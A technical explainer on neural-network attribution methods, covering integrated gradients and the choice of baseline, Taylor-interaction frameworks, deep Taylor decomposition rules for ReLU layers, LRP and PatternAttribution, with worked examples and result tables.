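f = max(0, x − 1) + 2 · max(0, x − 3)

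The ReLU network f(x) = max(0, x − 1) + 2 max(0, x − 3) equals 5 at x = 4, where its slope is 3. The nearest root is x̃ = 1, where the slope on the active side is only 1, so the relevance is 1 × 3 = 3 and the remainder is 2. Expanding instead at x̃ = 3, where the linear region containing x begins, removes the remainder. But f(3) = 2, so the zero-order term is 2 and the relevance is still 3. No single reference point attributes the full output of 5 to x.

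### Sensitivity analysis as a very short step

Sensitivity analysis doesn't look for a root, and its zero-order term keeps almost the entire output. Montavon and colleagues derive it by taking a small step of size δ against the gradient, to ξ = x − δ∇f(x). If the function is linear over that distance, the expansion around ξ is

f(x) = f(ξ) + δ · Σ_p (∂f/∂x_p)²

All the relevances approach zero as δ does. Because δ is arbitrary, only the ratios between relevances are meaningful. The method needs a single gradient evaluation, so it takes far less computation than a search.

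For z = 2x₁ + x₂ at (1, 1), a step of δ = 0.01 gives relevances of 0.04 and 0.01 and leaves 2.95 of the output of 3 in the zero-order term. Increasing δ to 0.6 reaches the unconstrained nearest root and gives relevances of 2.4 and 0.6. The ratio is 4:1 in both cases, so for a linear function, sensitivity analysis divides relevance in the same proportions as the nearest root but accounts for less of the output because its step stops short of the root.

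In a deep network, the gradient at x may give little information about the direction of the root. The function min(x, 1), which a ReLU network can compute as 1 − max(0, 1 − x), rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 its derivative is zero, so sensitivity analysis gives x no relevance, even though the output would be 0 if x were 0. Sensitivity scores are useful for finding which small changes would affect the output, but not for explaining how it reached its current value.

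### Integrated gradients and the difference from a baseline

Giving up the zero altogether leads to methods that explain f(x) − f(x̃). Integrated gradients uses the gradient along the whole straight line from the baseline x̃ to x:

IG_p(x) = (x_p − x̃_p) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_p(x̃ + α(x − x̃)) dα

The number α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) splits the formula into two parts, the distance from the baseline to the input and the gradients accumulated along the path between them.

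The attributions add up to the difference in output for any baseline. To see why, let g(α) = f(x̃ + α(x − x̃)) be the output at each point on the line. By the chain rule,

g′(α) = Σ_p (x_p − x̃_p) · ∂f/∂x_p(x̃ + α(x − x̃))

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 shows that the attributions sum to g(1) − g(0), which is f(x) − f(x̃). The kinks in a ReLU network don't change this result as long as the line crosses them instead of running along them, because isolated points don't affect an integral.

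For min(x, 1) at x = 2 with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. Its average is 0.5, so the attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1, the full output. For the function with two kinks, the slope averages 5/3 between the root at 1 and the input at 4, so the attribution is 3 × 5/3 = 5, again the full output.

Software approximates the integral with an average over a limited number of points. *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026) uses 100 steps to explain classifiers that detect depression from electrical recordings of the brain. Comparing the sum of the attributions with f(x) − f(x̃) is a quick way to check whether the steps are fine enough. It doesn't test whether the baseline is a good choice, because the proof works for any x̃.

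### How the baseline changes the explanation

An input that equals its baseline value always gets zero relevance, whatever its gradient, so black pixels never receive any when the baseline is black. In their 2020 paper, Deng and colleagues argue that the resulting heatmap favours white pixels, which can differ from the baseline by up to 255 brightness levels, and neglects black ones even when they make up the object. For example, a classifier might recognise a black cat by its fur, but the heatmap would highlight the pale sofa around it.

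To avoid this bias, Deng and colleagues want every input to differ from the baseline by a similar amount. Adding the same constant to every pixel would do this, but they note that it usually doesn't change the output, so there is nothing to explain. They instead average over several baselines that differ from x by small-variance random noise. They suspect that this is why integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradient maps over noisy copies of an image, work with slight noise and fail with strong noise. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) uses Taylor's theorem to connect the same two methods and to deal with the noise in integrated-gradients maps.

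The baseline also determines which inputs the line passes through. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* warns that the line from an all-zero baseline starts outside the range of the training data, where training has not constrained the gradients. Those gradients still count towards the attributions. The line from a blurred copy of the image can stay within that range, which is an argument for blurring. However, a blurred image may still contain enough of the object for the classifier to recognise it, and then the attributions cover only the part of the score that depends on fine detail.

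*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) measures the effect of the baseline using the classifier ResNet18 and 500 ImageNet images. Its metric, DiffID, compares how the class score changes when the most relevant pixels are inserted first with how it changes when they are deleted first, and a higher value is better. Two of the tested methods replace the straight line with another path. Guided integrated gradients adapts its path to the gradients, and spectral integrated gradients, the paper's own method, restores coarse structure before fine detail.

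| Method | Black baseline | Average colour | Blurred image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
| Guided integrated gradients | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 |
| Spectral integrated gradients | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

Replacing the black baseline with a blurred image nearly doubles the score of ordinary integrated gradients. The spectral path's score varies least across baselines, and the paper concludes that the path is robust to this choice. But most of its advantage over ordinary integrated gradients comes from using the black baseline. With the blurred one, the gap is only 0.01, so changing the baseline achieves much of what the new path does. The scores need some caution, because a baseline may have an advantage if it resembles what the deletion test uses to fill the deleted pixels.

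What counts as an absent feature depends on the data. The study of brain recordings uses one baseline of zeros, which represents no signal, and another of random noise, which keeps the mean and variance of the training data but disrupts patterns over time. If the classifier relies on rhythms, noise seems the better reference, since zeros also remove the overall strength of the signal.

A further option is to use many baselines. *FRInGe* (2026) credits Sturmfels and colleagues with the argument that different baselines represent different ideas of missingness, which is a reason to use a distribution instead of a single reference. Expected gradients does this by drawing baselines from a distribution, typically the data itself, and averaging the results of integrated gradients. Each run adds up to f(x) − f(x̃), so the average adds up to

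Σ_p R_p = f(x) − E[f(x̃)]

where E[f(x̃)] is the mean output over the baselines. This has a clear meaning when the baselines are ordinary data, because it compares x with a typical case. A pixel also gets no relevance automatically for being black, since most of the sampled images have another value there.

Averaging over baselines makes an explanation more stable, but someone still has to choose the distribution of baselines, and that choice affects the result. In their 2023 paper, Deng and colleagues give the example of a normal distribution centred on x. For a linear function, this makes every attribution zero on average, because each input is as likely to lie above its baseline as below it.

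### Reference values in regression

In regression, where a model predicts a quantity instead of a class, an output of zero often has no special meaning. For example, a prediction of 20 °C is the same as 68 °F, but an explanation of the 20 would account for the difference from 0 °C, while an explanation of the 68 would account for the difference from 0 °F, or about −18 °C. It makes more sense to choose a reference value y₀ that matters to the user and explain f(x) − y₀. The root points of this difference are the inputs for which the model predicts y₀.

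Suppose a model estimates the price of a house, in thousands, as 50 + 3 for each square metre + 20 for a garden. A house of 100 square metres with a garden costs 370. A typical house in the city has 70 square metres and a garden, and costs 280. Compared with that house, the difference of 90 comes entirely from the floor area. The neighbours' house has the same area as the first but no garden, and costs 350. Compared with that one, the difference of 20 comes entirely from the garden. Both explanations are correct, and a buyer might want either.

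Choosing the reference value y₀ fixes the total to be divided among the inputs, but each input's share also depends on the reference point. For example, a house of about 76.7 square metres without a garden also costs 280. With that house as the reference point, the floor area gets 70 and the garden gets 20.

*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) tests attribution methods on the Lorenz-63 system, three equations whose solutions circle chaotically around two lobes. With the average state as the baseline, integrated gradients ranks y as the most important variable overall. The other two variables have moderate importance on the lobes, and all three have little importance near the centre of the system. The low importance near the centre is partly due to the choice of baseline, because the method multiplies the gradient by each input's difference from its baseline value, and those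 differences are small there.

According to the paper, an explicit baseline has the advantage of making clear what the explanation compares. However, the paper warns that the physical system may never reach an average state, and this is common with many variables. The average of a hundred weather maps, for instance, could have none of the sharp fronts that appear on every individual map. Training on real states does not ensure that a model gives sensible outputs for such an average.

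### Sharing out the remainder

The other way to account for the whole output is to keep the higher-order terms and assign them to inputs. In their 2020 paper, Deng and colleagues start with the terms that involve only one input. For f = x², expanding around 0 left all 9 units in the remainder at x = 3. The second-order term is ½ · f″(0) · 3² = 9, and all of it can be assigned to x because x is the only variable in it.

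Their 2023 paper extends this to terms of every order. The *independent effect* ψ(i) is the sum of all the terms that involve only input i. The *interaction effect* J(S) is the sum of all the terms that involve every input in a group S and no others. If the series converges, the output is

f(x) = f(x̃) + Σ_i ψ(i) + Σ_S J(S)

where the last sum covers all groups of two or more inputs. Deng and colleagues also prove that J(S) equals the Harsanyi dividend, a quantity from game theory:

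J(S) = Σ_{T⊆S} (−1)^(|S|−|T|) · f(x_T)

Here x_T is the input with everything outside the group T set to its baseline value, and |T| is the number of inputs in T. For two inputs, the formula takes the output with both present, subtracts the output with each one alone, and adds back the output with neither. The formula calculates an interaction without derivatives, which matters for ReLU networks because they aren't differentiable everywhere. Deng and colleagues' Taylor analysis instead approximates ReLU networks by networks with a smooth activation.

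Fourteen attribution methods are then different ways of sharing these effects among the inputs. For f = x₁²x₂ at (2, 3), with the origin as the baseline, the output is 12, and all of it comes from the interaction between x₁ and x₂. As in the study-room example, the Shapley value splits it equally, giving 6 to each input, while occlusion gives the full 12 to each. Integrated gradients divides each term in proportion to the powers of its variables, so x₁ gets two thirds, or 8, and x₂ gets 4.

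Deng and colleagues propose that a faithful method should assign each independent effect entirely to its own input and divide each interaction only among the inputs involved, with nothing left unassigned. The Shapley value, integrated gradients and the Rescale version of DeepLIFT satisfy these principles. Gradient × input keeps only first-order terms. Deep Taylor decomposition gives zero to inputs that contribute negatively and reassigns their effects to those that contribute positively, so an input can receive credit for an effect it had no part in.

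The 2020 paper tested a similar idea on ImageNet and on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Across seven methods, attribution performance had a strong positive correlation with the number of principles each method followed. But this is a small sample, and correct assignment was only one of the paper's three principles, so we can't infer from the correlation how much the sharing of interactions contributed.

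The 6–6 and 8–4 splits both satisfy the principles, so the principles give no reason to prefer either. They also apply only after someone has chosen a baseline. The product x₁x₂ at (2, 3) is entirely an interaction when the baseline is the origin, but entirely an independent effect of x₁ when the baseline is (0, 3). Interactions therefore depend on both the network and the baseline. *Unifying Fourteen Post-Hoc Attribution Methods With Taylor Interactions* (2024), the published version of the 2023 paper, notes that there is no universally accepted criterion for preferring one attribution method to another.

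### Calculating the higher-order terms

The number of higher-order derivatives grows quickly, and standard software is slow to compute them. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *HOPE*, describe a faster method that works backward from the output, one layer at a time. At each layer it converts the derivatives with respect to the layer's output into derivatives with respect to its input. For one input and a function h(g(x)), the second derivative is

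g″(x) · h′(g(x)) + g′(x)² · h″(g(x))

HOPE collects the factors that come from g into a matrix, so one multiplication per layer converts the derivatives of every order. For a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, HOPE calculated the first six orders of single-pixel derivatives in 0.05 seconds. Autograd, the standard tool Xiao and colleagues used for comparison, took almost 19 minutes and ran out of memory at the seventh order.

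In one test, a network trained to reproduce y = (x₁² + x₂)/2 was expanded to second order around three reference points. Without the small terms, the polynomials were 0.55x₁² + 0.51x₂, 0.53x₁² + 0.45x₂ and 0.50x₁² + 0.48x₂, all close to the correct formula. Agreement like this is a useful check that an explanation doesn't depend on the reference point, although few trained networks will represent such a simple function.

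A Taylor series can be fast to compute and still not be useful. Xiao and colleagues also compared a network's tenth derivative with its first at different weight sizes. With small weights, the tenth derivative was about 10⁻¹⁹ times the first, so the higher-order terms hardly mattered. With weights a thousand times larger, it was 7 × 10⁹ times the first. Even after division by 10!, the tenth-order term at a distance of 1 from the reference point would be about 2,000 times the first-order term. Adding a few more orders could then make the expansion worse.

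For ReLU networks, HOPE provides only first-order terms, because every higher derivative is zero wherever it exists. The remainder comes from crossing into other linear regions, and derivatives at the reference point contain no information about those crossings.

Xiao and colleagues also made heatmaps for a digit classifier. For each pixel, they summed the Taylor terms that involve only that pixel, using an increase of 1. The maps matched those made by changing the pixels one by one, and took 0.002 seconds instead of 0.342. But both methods change one pixel at a time, so the match shows that the derivatives are accurate. It doesn't show how to divide an effect among several pixels that jointly produce it.

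### Letting a score divide the interactions

A fixed rule such as equal shares may not suit every prediction. Tang, Esnaola and Panoutsos (2025), in *TaylorPODA*, keep Deng and colleagues' three principles from 2023 under new names and make the shares adjustable:

R_i = ψ(i) + Σ_{S∋i} ξ_{i,S} · J(S)

The sum covers every group S that contains input i, and ξ_{i,S} is that input's share of the interaction. The shares in each group are positive and add up to 1, so the relevances add up to the difference between the network's output and the baseline output. The baseline output here is an average over possible values of the masked inputs.

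To choose the shares, TaylorPODA tries random combinations and keeps the one with the lowest area under the prediction recovery error curve (AUP). AUP is computed by revealing the inputs one at a time, from most to least relevant, and adding up the prediction's distance from its final value after each step. A low AUP means the top-ranked inputs are enough to recover most of the prediction.

Tang and colleagues tested the method on small networks with smooth activations, using 100 samples from each of six tabular datasets. They compared it with SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values, and with WeightedSHAP. WeightedSHAP also adapts its weights to lower AUP, but it doesn't guarantee that the attributions add up to the correct total.

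| Dataset | SHAP | WeightedSHAP | TaylorPODA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 0.874 | 0.519 | 0.601 |
| Rice | 0.668 | 0.470 | 0.493 |
| Titanic | 0.516 | 0.392 | 0.444 |
| Abalone | 0.161 | 0.104 | 0.092 |
| California | 0.186 | 0.133 | 0.154 |
| Concrete | 0.274 | 0.226 | 0.221 |

TaylorPODA has a lower AUP than SHAP on every dataset, and WeightedSHAP has the lowest on four of the six. This is unsurprising, since both methods optimise AUP and SHAP does not. Tang and colleagues therefore also report how well the top-ranked inputs reproduce the prediction, using further measures. On the three classification datasets, TaylorPODA improves on SHAP by at most 0.01. On the three regression datasets, it reduces the error by between 20% and 58%. These measures also depend only on the ranking of the inputs, so they are closely related to AUP.

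AUP depends only on the order of the relevances, not their sizes, which is a serious limitation for a method meant to divide a quantity. In the example f = x₁²x₂, if masking sets an input to zero, revealing either input alone gives an output of 0 and revealing both gives 12. The AUP is 12 in either order, so it can't distinguish relevances of 8 and 4 from 6 and 6, or even from 1 and 11. Even when one order scores better, many different divisions of the output produce that order, and the random search picks one of them.

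The computation also grows exponentially, because each extra input doubles the number of groups. On handwritten digits, which have 784 pixels, Tang and colleagues had to limit group size. Their heatmaps resembled those of SHAP and WeightedSHAP, and highlighted the places on the left where an 8 is closed and a 3 is open. Deep Taylor decomposition avoids most of this computation by expanding one neuron at a time, since a short formula gives the nearest root of a single ReLU neuron.

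## Decomposing a ReLU network one layer at a time

Deep Taylor decomposition (DTD) looks for a root of each neuron separately, which is easy because an active ReLU neuron is a linear function of its inputs. Montavon and colleagues describe the method as divide and conquer.

### From one layer to the one below

The relevance of the output is its own value, R_f = f(x). DTD then repeats four steps until it reaches the input:

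1. Treat the relevance R_j of each neuron j as a function of the activations x_i, the outputs of the neurons in the layer below.
2. Choose a root point x̃⁽ʲ⁾ of that function, which is a set of lower-layer activations that would make R_j zero.
3. Expand R_j around this root. The first-order term for x_i is the relevance that neuron j passes down to neuron i.
4. Add up the relevance that neuron i receives from all the neurons above it. The sum is R_i.

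If none of the expansions leaves a remainder, the heatmap adds up to f(x).

Montavon and colleagues start with a network that has one hidden layer and adds up its activations:

x_j = max(0, Σ_i w_ij x_i + b_j) and f = Σ_j x_j

Here w_ij is the weight from input i to hidden neuron j, and b_j is the neuron's bias. The upper step has only one possible root, because ReLU outputs can't be negative and so sum to zero only when all of them are zero. Every derivative is 1 there, so the expansion gives each hidden neuron a relevance equal to its activation, R_j = x_j. The lower step therefore needs a root of a single ReLU neuron.

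### One formula for every search direction

Suppose a neuron is active, with weights w, bias b and relevance R_j = w·x + b. Its output falls to zero on the plane w·x̃ + b = 0, which contains infinitely many points. To pick one, we start at x and move in some direction v until we reach the plane:

x̃ = x − t·v, where t = (w·x + b)/(w·v) = R_j/(w·v)

The value of t follows from substituting x̃ into the equation of the plane. The ReLU has a kink on the plane itself, so DTD uses the gradient from the active side, which is w. The relevance of input i is w_i times the difference x_i − x̃_i = t·v_i:

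R_i = w_i v_i (w·v)⁻¹ R_j

With several neurons in the upper layer, we apply the formula to each and add the results.

The fractions w_i v_i/(w·v) add up to 1 for every direction v that reaches the plane, so conservation holds automatically and doesn't help in choosing v. Positivity does narrow the choice, because it requires that no product w_i v_i has the opposite sign to w·v. Montavon and colleagues choose v mainly based on which values the inputs can take.

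If the inputs can be any real numbers, the natural choice is v = w, because the nearest root lies along that direction. This gives the w² rule, which divides relevance using only the weights, so an input of zero can receive as much relevance as a large one.

In the upper layers, the inputs are ReLU activations, which cannot be negative, but the nearest root may have negative values. Finding the nearest root without negative values would require solving an optimisation problem for every neuron. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Taylor Decomposition of Neural Networks*, avoid this by choosing a root that may be farther away but is easy to find. To reach it, the z⁺ rule shrinks the inputs with positive weights towards zero and leaves the others unchanged.

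Each pixel has a lowest possible value l_i and a highest possible value h_i. The z^B rule moves pixels with positive weights towards l_i and pixels with negative weights towards h_i, so the image moves towards the one that suppresses the neuron most.

The γ rule came later, in 2019 work by Montavon and colleagues. It moves every input towards zero, but those with positive weights move 1 + γ times as fast. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) describes the rule's purpose as emphasising positive influences on the prediction. With γ = 0 the rule becomes the z rule, which follows the straight line to the origin, and as γ grows it approaches the z⁺ rule.

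In the table, w_i⁺ is the weight if positive and zero otherwise, and w_i⁻ is the weight if negative and zero otherwise. Dividing input i's product by the sum of the products gives the fraction of R_j that input i receives.

| Rule | Search direction v_i | Product w_i v_i | Intended inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| w² | w_i | w_i² | any real numbers |
| z⁺ | x_i if w_i > 0, otherwise 0 | x_i w_i⁺ | non-negative activations |
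| z^B | x_i − l_i if w_i > 0, x_i − h_i if w_i < 0 | x_i w_i − l_i w_i⁺ − h_i w_i⁻ | pixels between l_i and h_i |
| γ | (1 + γ)x_i if w_i > 0, otherwise x_i | x_i(w_i + γw_i⁺) | non-negative activations |
| z | x_i | x_i w_i | any range that includes zero |

### One neuron, several explanations

A neuron with weights (2, −1) and bias −1 receives the input (3, 2). Its output is 6 − 2 − 1 = 3, so there are 3 units of relevance to divide. For the z^B rule, both inputs range from 0 to 4.

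| Rule | Search direction | Root point | Relevance of x₁ | Relevance of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w² | (2, −1) | (1.8, 2.6) | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| z⁺ | (3, 0) | (1.5, 2) | 3 | 0 |
| z^B | (3, −2) | (1.875, 2.75) | 2.25 | 0.75 |
| γ, with γ = 1 | (6, 2) | (1.2, 1.4) | 3.6 | −0.6 |
| z | (3, 2) | (0.75, 0.5) | 4.5 | −1.5 |

Substituting any of these root points into 2x₁ − x₂ − 1 gives zero, and each pair of relevances adds up to 3. The sign of x₂'s relevance depends on the rule. The z rule gives x₂ −1.5 because its negative weight lowers the output. The z^B rule gives it 0.75 because x₂ is 2 in the input but 2.75 at the root, and the lower value raises the output. That is reasonable as a comparison with the root, but someone reading the heatmap could easily think that x₂ activated the neuron. In an image, a dark pixel can likewise receive relevance because a bright one would have suppressed the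 neuron.

The z⁺ rule leaves x₂ as it is and gives it nothing. This conceals the fact that x₂ reduced the output by 2.

We could also expand the active neuron's linear function, 2x₁ − x₂ − 1, at the origin. The relevances are then 6 and −2, and the remaining −1 is the zero-order term, which belongs to the bias. Since this term isn't zero, the origin isn't a root of the linear function. The ReLU does output zero at the origin, but its gradient there is also zero, so expanding the ReLU itself would give both inputs zero relevance.

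Expanding every neuron's active linear function at the origin turns DTD into gradient × input. Suppose a neuron's relevance is its activation multiplied by the output's derivative with respect to that activation. The neuron then passes x_i w_ij times this derivative to input i. By the chain rule, summing over all the neurons that receive input i gives x_i times the output's derivative with respect to x_i, so the inputs' relevance has the same form. Relevance has this form at the output, where the derivative is 1, so it has the same form at every layer down to the network's input.

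To see how relevances add up over several neurons, suppose a second hidden neuron has weights (1, 1) and bias −1, and the network outputs the sum of the two neurons. At (3, 2) the second neuron's activation is 4, so f = 7. The z⁺ rule divides this activation into 2.4 for x₁ and 1.6 for x₂, using the root (0.6, 0.4). Adding the first neuron's relevances of 3 and 0 gives totals of 5.4 for x₁ and 1.6 for x₂. These totals sum to 7, but they come from two different root points, (1.5, 2) and (0.6, 0.4). A DTD heatmap therefore has no single reference image to compare with the original.

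### Why the biases must not be positive

The derivation assumes that b_j ≤ 0 for every neuron, which guarantees that a search in the chosen direction finds a root among the allowed inputs. For the z⁺ rule, the search moves towards a point where all inputs with positive weights are zero. Only non-positive terms remain at that point, so the neuron must switch off on the way there. The z^B rule also needs l_i ≤ 0 ≤ h_i, so that no pixel contributes positively at the end of its path.

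Changing the bias in the example from −1 to 3 raises the output to 7. The z⁺ search then finds a zero of the output only at (−0.5, 2), where x₁ is negative, which is impossible for the output of a ReLU. The rule gives all 7 units to x₁, although x₁ contributes only 6 and the extra unit comes from the bias.

Trained networks usually have some positive biases. Montavon and colleagues treat each one as an extra neuron that can receive relevance, and add max(0, b_j) to the denominator. In the example, x₁ gets 6/9 of the 7 units, or 4.67, and the bias gets the other 2.33. This avoids crediting x₁ with the bias's effect, but the input relevances no longer sum to the output.

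### Relevance models for deeper networks

In a deeper network, a hidden neuron's relevance R_j also depends on how the layers above use its activation. A neuron that detects fur may be highly active but have no relevance to the class "bus". R_j is therefore no longer a known function of the activations below, so DTD expands a substitute, which Montavon and colleagues call a relevance model.

Their min-max model is a small network trained to predict relevance from the lower activations:

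y_j = max(0, Σ_i x_i v_ij + a_j) and R̂ = Σ_j y_j, with a_j = min(0, Σ_l R_l v_lj + d_j)

The v's and d_j are learned parameters. The bias a_j depends on the relevances R_l in the layer above and is never positive, so it can switch off a feature that isn't relevant to the upper layers. Because this model has the same form as the network with one hidden layer, the same rules apply. However, the rules divide the predicted relevance R̂, so any prediction error becomes an error in conservation.

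Training such models for a large network would be expensive, so Montavon and colleagues also derive a training-free version. Suppose the z⁺ rule has already passed relevance down to layer k. Taking x_k out of the formula gives

R_k = x_k · c_k, where c_k = Σ_l w_kl⁺ R_l / Σ_k′ x_k′ w_k′l⁺

Here l runs over the neurons above, and the sum over k′ adds up the positive contributions to neuron l. The top-down factor c_k measures how much the upper layers rely on neuron k. The training-free model treats c_k as constant, so R_k is a ReLU neuron whose weights and bias are multiplied by c_k. This scaling changes neither the root point nor the fractions in the general formula, so the same rules apply. The same argument then applies to the next layer down.

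The factor c isn't strictly constant, since x_k appears in its denominator. Montavon and colleagues argue that one activation has little effect on a sum over many neurons. Suppose only two neurons, with activations 3 and 1, feed an output neuron with weights of 1 and a bias of −1. The output is 3, and c is 3/4. If the first activation drops to zero, the output and c also drop to zero. But if many neurons have activations that add up to 400, and the bias is −100, c is again 3/4, and removing one activation of 3 only lowers it to 0.748.

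This argument works for one neuron at a time. Moving to a root changes inputs that many neurons share, so their activations can change together and their effects on c may add up. Sixt and Landgraf accept a constant factor only as a local approximation, provided the root stays in the same linear region.

Pooling needs a similar approximation. Montavon and colleagues write the pooled activation as the sum of the pool's activations times a ratio, and treat this ratio as constant too. Relevance is then divided in proportion to the activations. In a max-pooling layer, activations of 4, 1 and 1 would receive two thirds, one sixth and one sixth of the relevance, even though the layer passed on only the 4.

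The argument for a constant factor assumes the z⁺ rule in the layer above, so the training-free model uses z⁺ in every layer except the first. The first layer can use the w² or z^B rule instead, depending on the input.

DTD can also start from something other than a class score. An autoencoder is a network trained to reproduce its input from a compressed version of it, and a large reconstruction error is a sign of an unusual input. Kobayashi, Khasanova and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Autoencoders*, explain the error

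e = (1/m) Σ_i (x_i − x̂_i)²

where x̂ is the reconstruction and m is the number of values. Holding the input x fixed, the only root is x̂ = x, a perfect reconstruction. As with f = x² at 0, the gradient is zero there, but the second-order terms recover the entire error. None of them involves two outputs at once, so output i gets (x_i − x̂_i)²/m. The usual layer rules then carry this relevance back through the network to the input. In an example image of a damaged hazelnut, the resulting heatmap concentrates on the damage, while a map of the raw reconstruction errors also highlights the nut's outline.

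### The handwritten-digit experiments

Montavon and colleagues tested DTD on images made by placing two MNIST digits side by side. The network had to detect a digit from 0 to 3 next to a distractor from 4 to 9. They trained it to output 100 when such a digit was present and 0 otherwise, so that all positive examples would have about the same amount of relevance to distribute. The images were 28 × 56 pixels, with values from −0.5 for black to 1.5 for white, and they kept all biases at or below zero during training.

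The first network summed the activations of 400 hidden neurons. The second had two such stages. Its first 400 neurons fed 100 units, each summing a group of four, and these units fed another 400 neurons whose sum was the output.

For comparison, Montavon and colleagues also expanded each network as a whole around its nearest root. As noted earlier, they accepted the nearest point x̃ where f(x̃) < 0.1·f(x), so up to a tenth of the output could remain in the zero-order term. They compared this method with sensitivity analysis and DTD, with the following results for the deeper network:

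| Method | Conservation | Heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity analysis | not designed to conserve the output | uneven, with relevance on the empty border and the distractor |
| Nearest root of the whole network | positive, but loses relevance | ignores the background but marks parts of the distractor |
| DTD, min-max model | nearly conservative | balanced, less affected by the distractor |
| DTD, training-free model | fully conservative | similar to the min-max model |

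In the one-layer network, the nearest-root method also lost a large fraction of the relevance. Any loss beyond a tenth of the output must have gone into the remainder, probably because many of the 400 neurons had switched off at the reference point, as one of the two ReLUs did in the earlier example with two kinks.

The one-layer experiment also compared two DTD rules. The w² rule produced heatmaps that were blurred and slightly misaligned with the digits. The z^B heatmaps were also blurred, but they covered each whole digit and matched its position. This result supports choosing the rule based on the range of the inputs.

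The general formula guarantees that the training-free model conserves relevance perfectly whenever the biases are non-positive, so the plots of total relevance against output mainly confirm that the code works. The training-free heatmaps also looked as good as those from the trained relevance model. This is more informative, because if treating the top-down factor as constant did serious damage, we might have seen it in this comparison. But the networks were small and built to satisfy the method's assumptions, and Montavon and colleagues judged the heatmaps by eye.

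### The ImageNet demonstration

Montavon and colleagues applied training-free DTD to CaffeNet and GoogleNet without retraining either network. They used z^B in the first layer and z⁺ in all the others, treated positive biases as extra neurons, and skipped the normalisation layers during the backward pass. They compared the results only with sensitivity analysis, because finding roots for a whole ImageNet classifier took too much computation.

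The heatmaps marked a shark's dorsal fin and a cat's head, but not the horizontal lines above the cat. In a picture of two frogs, DTD highlighted both, while sensitivity analysis gave one more importance than the other. The map was more diffuse for overlapping sheep against a background of the same colour. GoogleNet, the more accurate network, produced sharper maps that depended less on context.

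In a close-up of a volcano, the heatmaps also had visible patterns, spaced 4 pixels apart for CaffeNet and 2 for GoogleNet. These spacings match the steps in which each network's first-layer filters move across the image.

These examples are encouraging, but we can't judge from a few photographs how often the method works. We also can't tell from the heatmaps whether the network used the dorsal fin or whether the method tends to highlight distinctive outlines regardless of what the network does.

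The supplement to the 2015 paper compares DTD with LRP's αβ rule, which treats positive and negative contributions separately:

R_i = (α · x_i w_i⁺/Σ_i′ x_i′ w_i′⁺ − β · x_i w_i⁻/Σ_i′ x_i′ w_i′⁻) · R_j, with α − β = 1

This is the version without biases. For non-negative inputs, α = 1 and β = 0 give the z⁺ rule. Setting α = 2 and β = 1 gives the example neuron's inputs relevances of 6 and −3, which correspond to the root (0, −1), another impossible set of ReLU activations.

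Montavon and colleagues found that LRP produced sharper maps than DTD and put very little relevance on irrelevant parts of the image, but its best settings varied. With α = 2 and β = 1, it worked well on CaffeNet, produced maps that were too sparse on GoogleNet, and assigned a lot of negative relevance on MNIST. The tutorial *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) likewise found α = 1 and β = 0 more stable on GoogleNet. DTD's maps looked similar in every setting without any tuning. Montavon and colleagues left for future work the question of why rules without a Taylor derivation produced sharper maps.

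### Learning the search direction from data

Knowing the possible range of the inputs may not be enough to find a good root. Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017) argue in *Learning how to explain neural networks* that an explanation method should at least give the right answer for a linear model, and that several popular methods fail to do so.

In their example, each input is the sum of a signal, which carries the quantity y the model must predict, and a distractor, which carries no information about y. The signal is y·(1, 0) and the distractor is ε·(1, 1), where ε is random. The weights (1, −1) cancel the distractor, so the output is exactly y. With y = 1 and ε = 2, the input is (3, 2) and the output is 1. Only the signal should receive relevance, so x₁ should get 1 and x₂ should get 0. The z rule gives them 3 and −2, because it includes the distractor in both.

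The z⁺ rule gives the correct answer here only by luck. If the signal were y·(0.5, −0.5) instead, the same weights would still recover y, and with y = 1 and ε = 2.5 the input would again be (3, 2). But the correct relevances would now be 0.5 and 0.5, which is what the w² rule gives. The weights, input and output are the same in both cases, so no rule that uses only these can be right in both. The correct relevances also depend on how the inputs vary with y across the data.

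In DTD, the ideal root point is the distractor, which is (2, 2) in the first case and (2.5, 2.5) in the second. Kindermans and colleagues estimate the signal from data and use it to set the root. To judge an estimate, they subtract it from the input and measure how well a linear function of the remainder predicts the neuron's output. If the estimate is good, the remainder does not correlate with the output.

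If the estimated signal is a fixed direction a multiplied by the output y, this condition determines the direction:

a = cov[x, y]/var(y)

Each component of the vector a measures how much the corresponding input changes, on average, when the output increases by 1. Kindermans and colleagues call this vector the pattern and their version of DTD PatternAttribution. *Software and application patterns for explanation methods* (2019) describes PatternAttribution as a search for each neuron's root in the direction of its pattern. Setting v = a in the general formula gives R_i = w_i a_i R_j, because the definition of a makes w·a equal to 1.

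Kindermans and colleagues report that, on VGG16, learned directions capture more information about the neurons' outputs than the weight vectors do. This is expected, since the directions are learned for that purpose. The researchers also report that their experiment with degraded images supports the method, which is more independent evidence.

PatternAttribution needs representative data, and its explanations depend on that data as well as on the network. If a feature always occurs with the object in the training images, it belongs to the pattern. The search may also leave the range of possible activations. Still, the linear example is a strong argument against expecting the weights and the input alone to determine the right root.

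### Mixing rules by layer

Most later work on LRP combines several rules in one network, partly because every rule has a weakness when used in every layer. According to *Human-Centered Evaluation of XAI Methods* (2023), using the z rule throughout usually gives noisy explanations, so people generally reserve it for the upper layers. The z⁺ rule gives smoother maps, but they can look the same whichever class we explain, as happened with Gu and colleagues' photograph of a zebra and an elephant.

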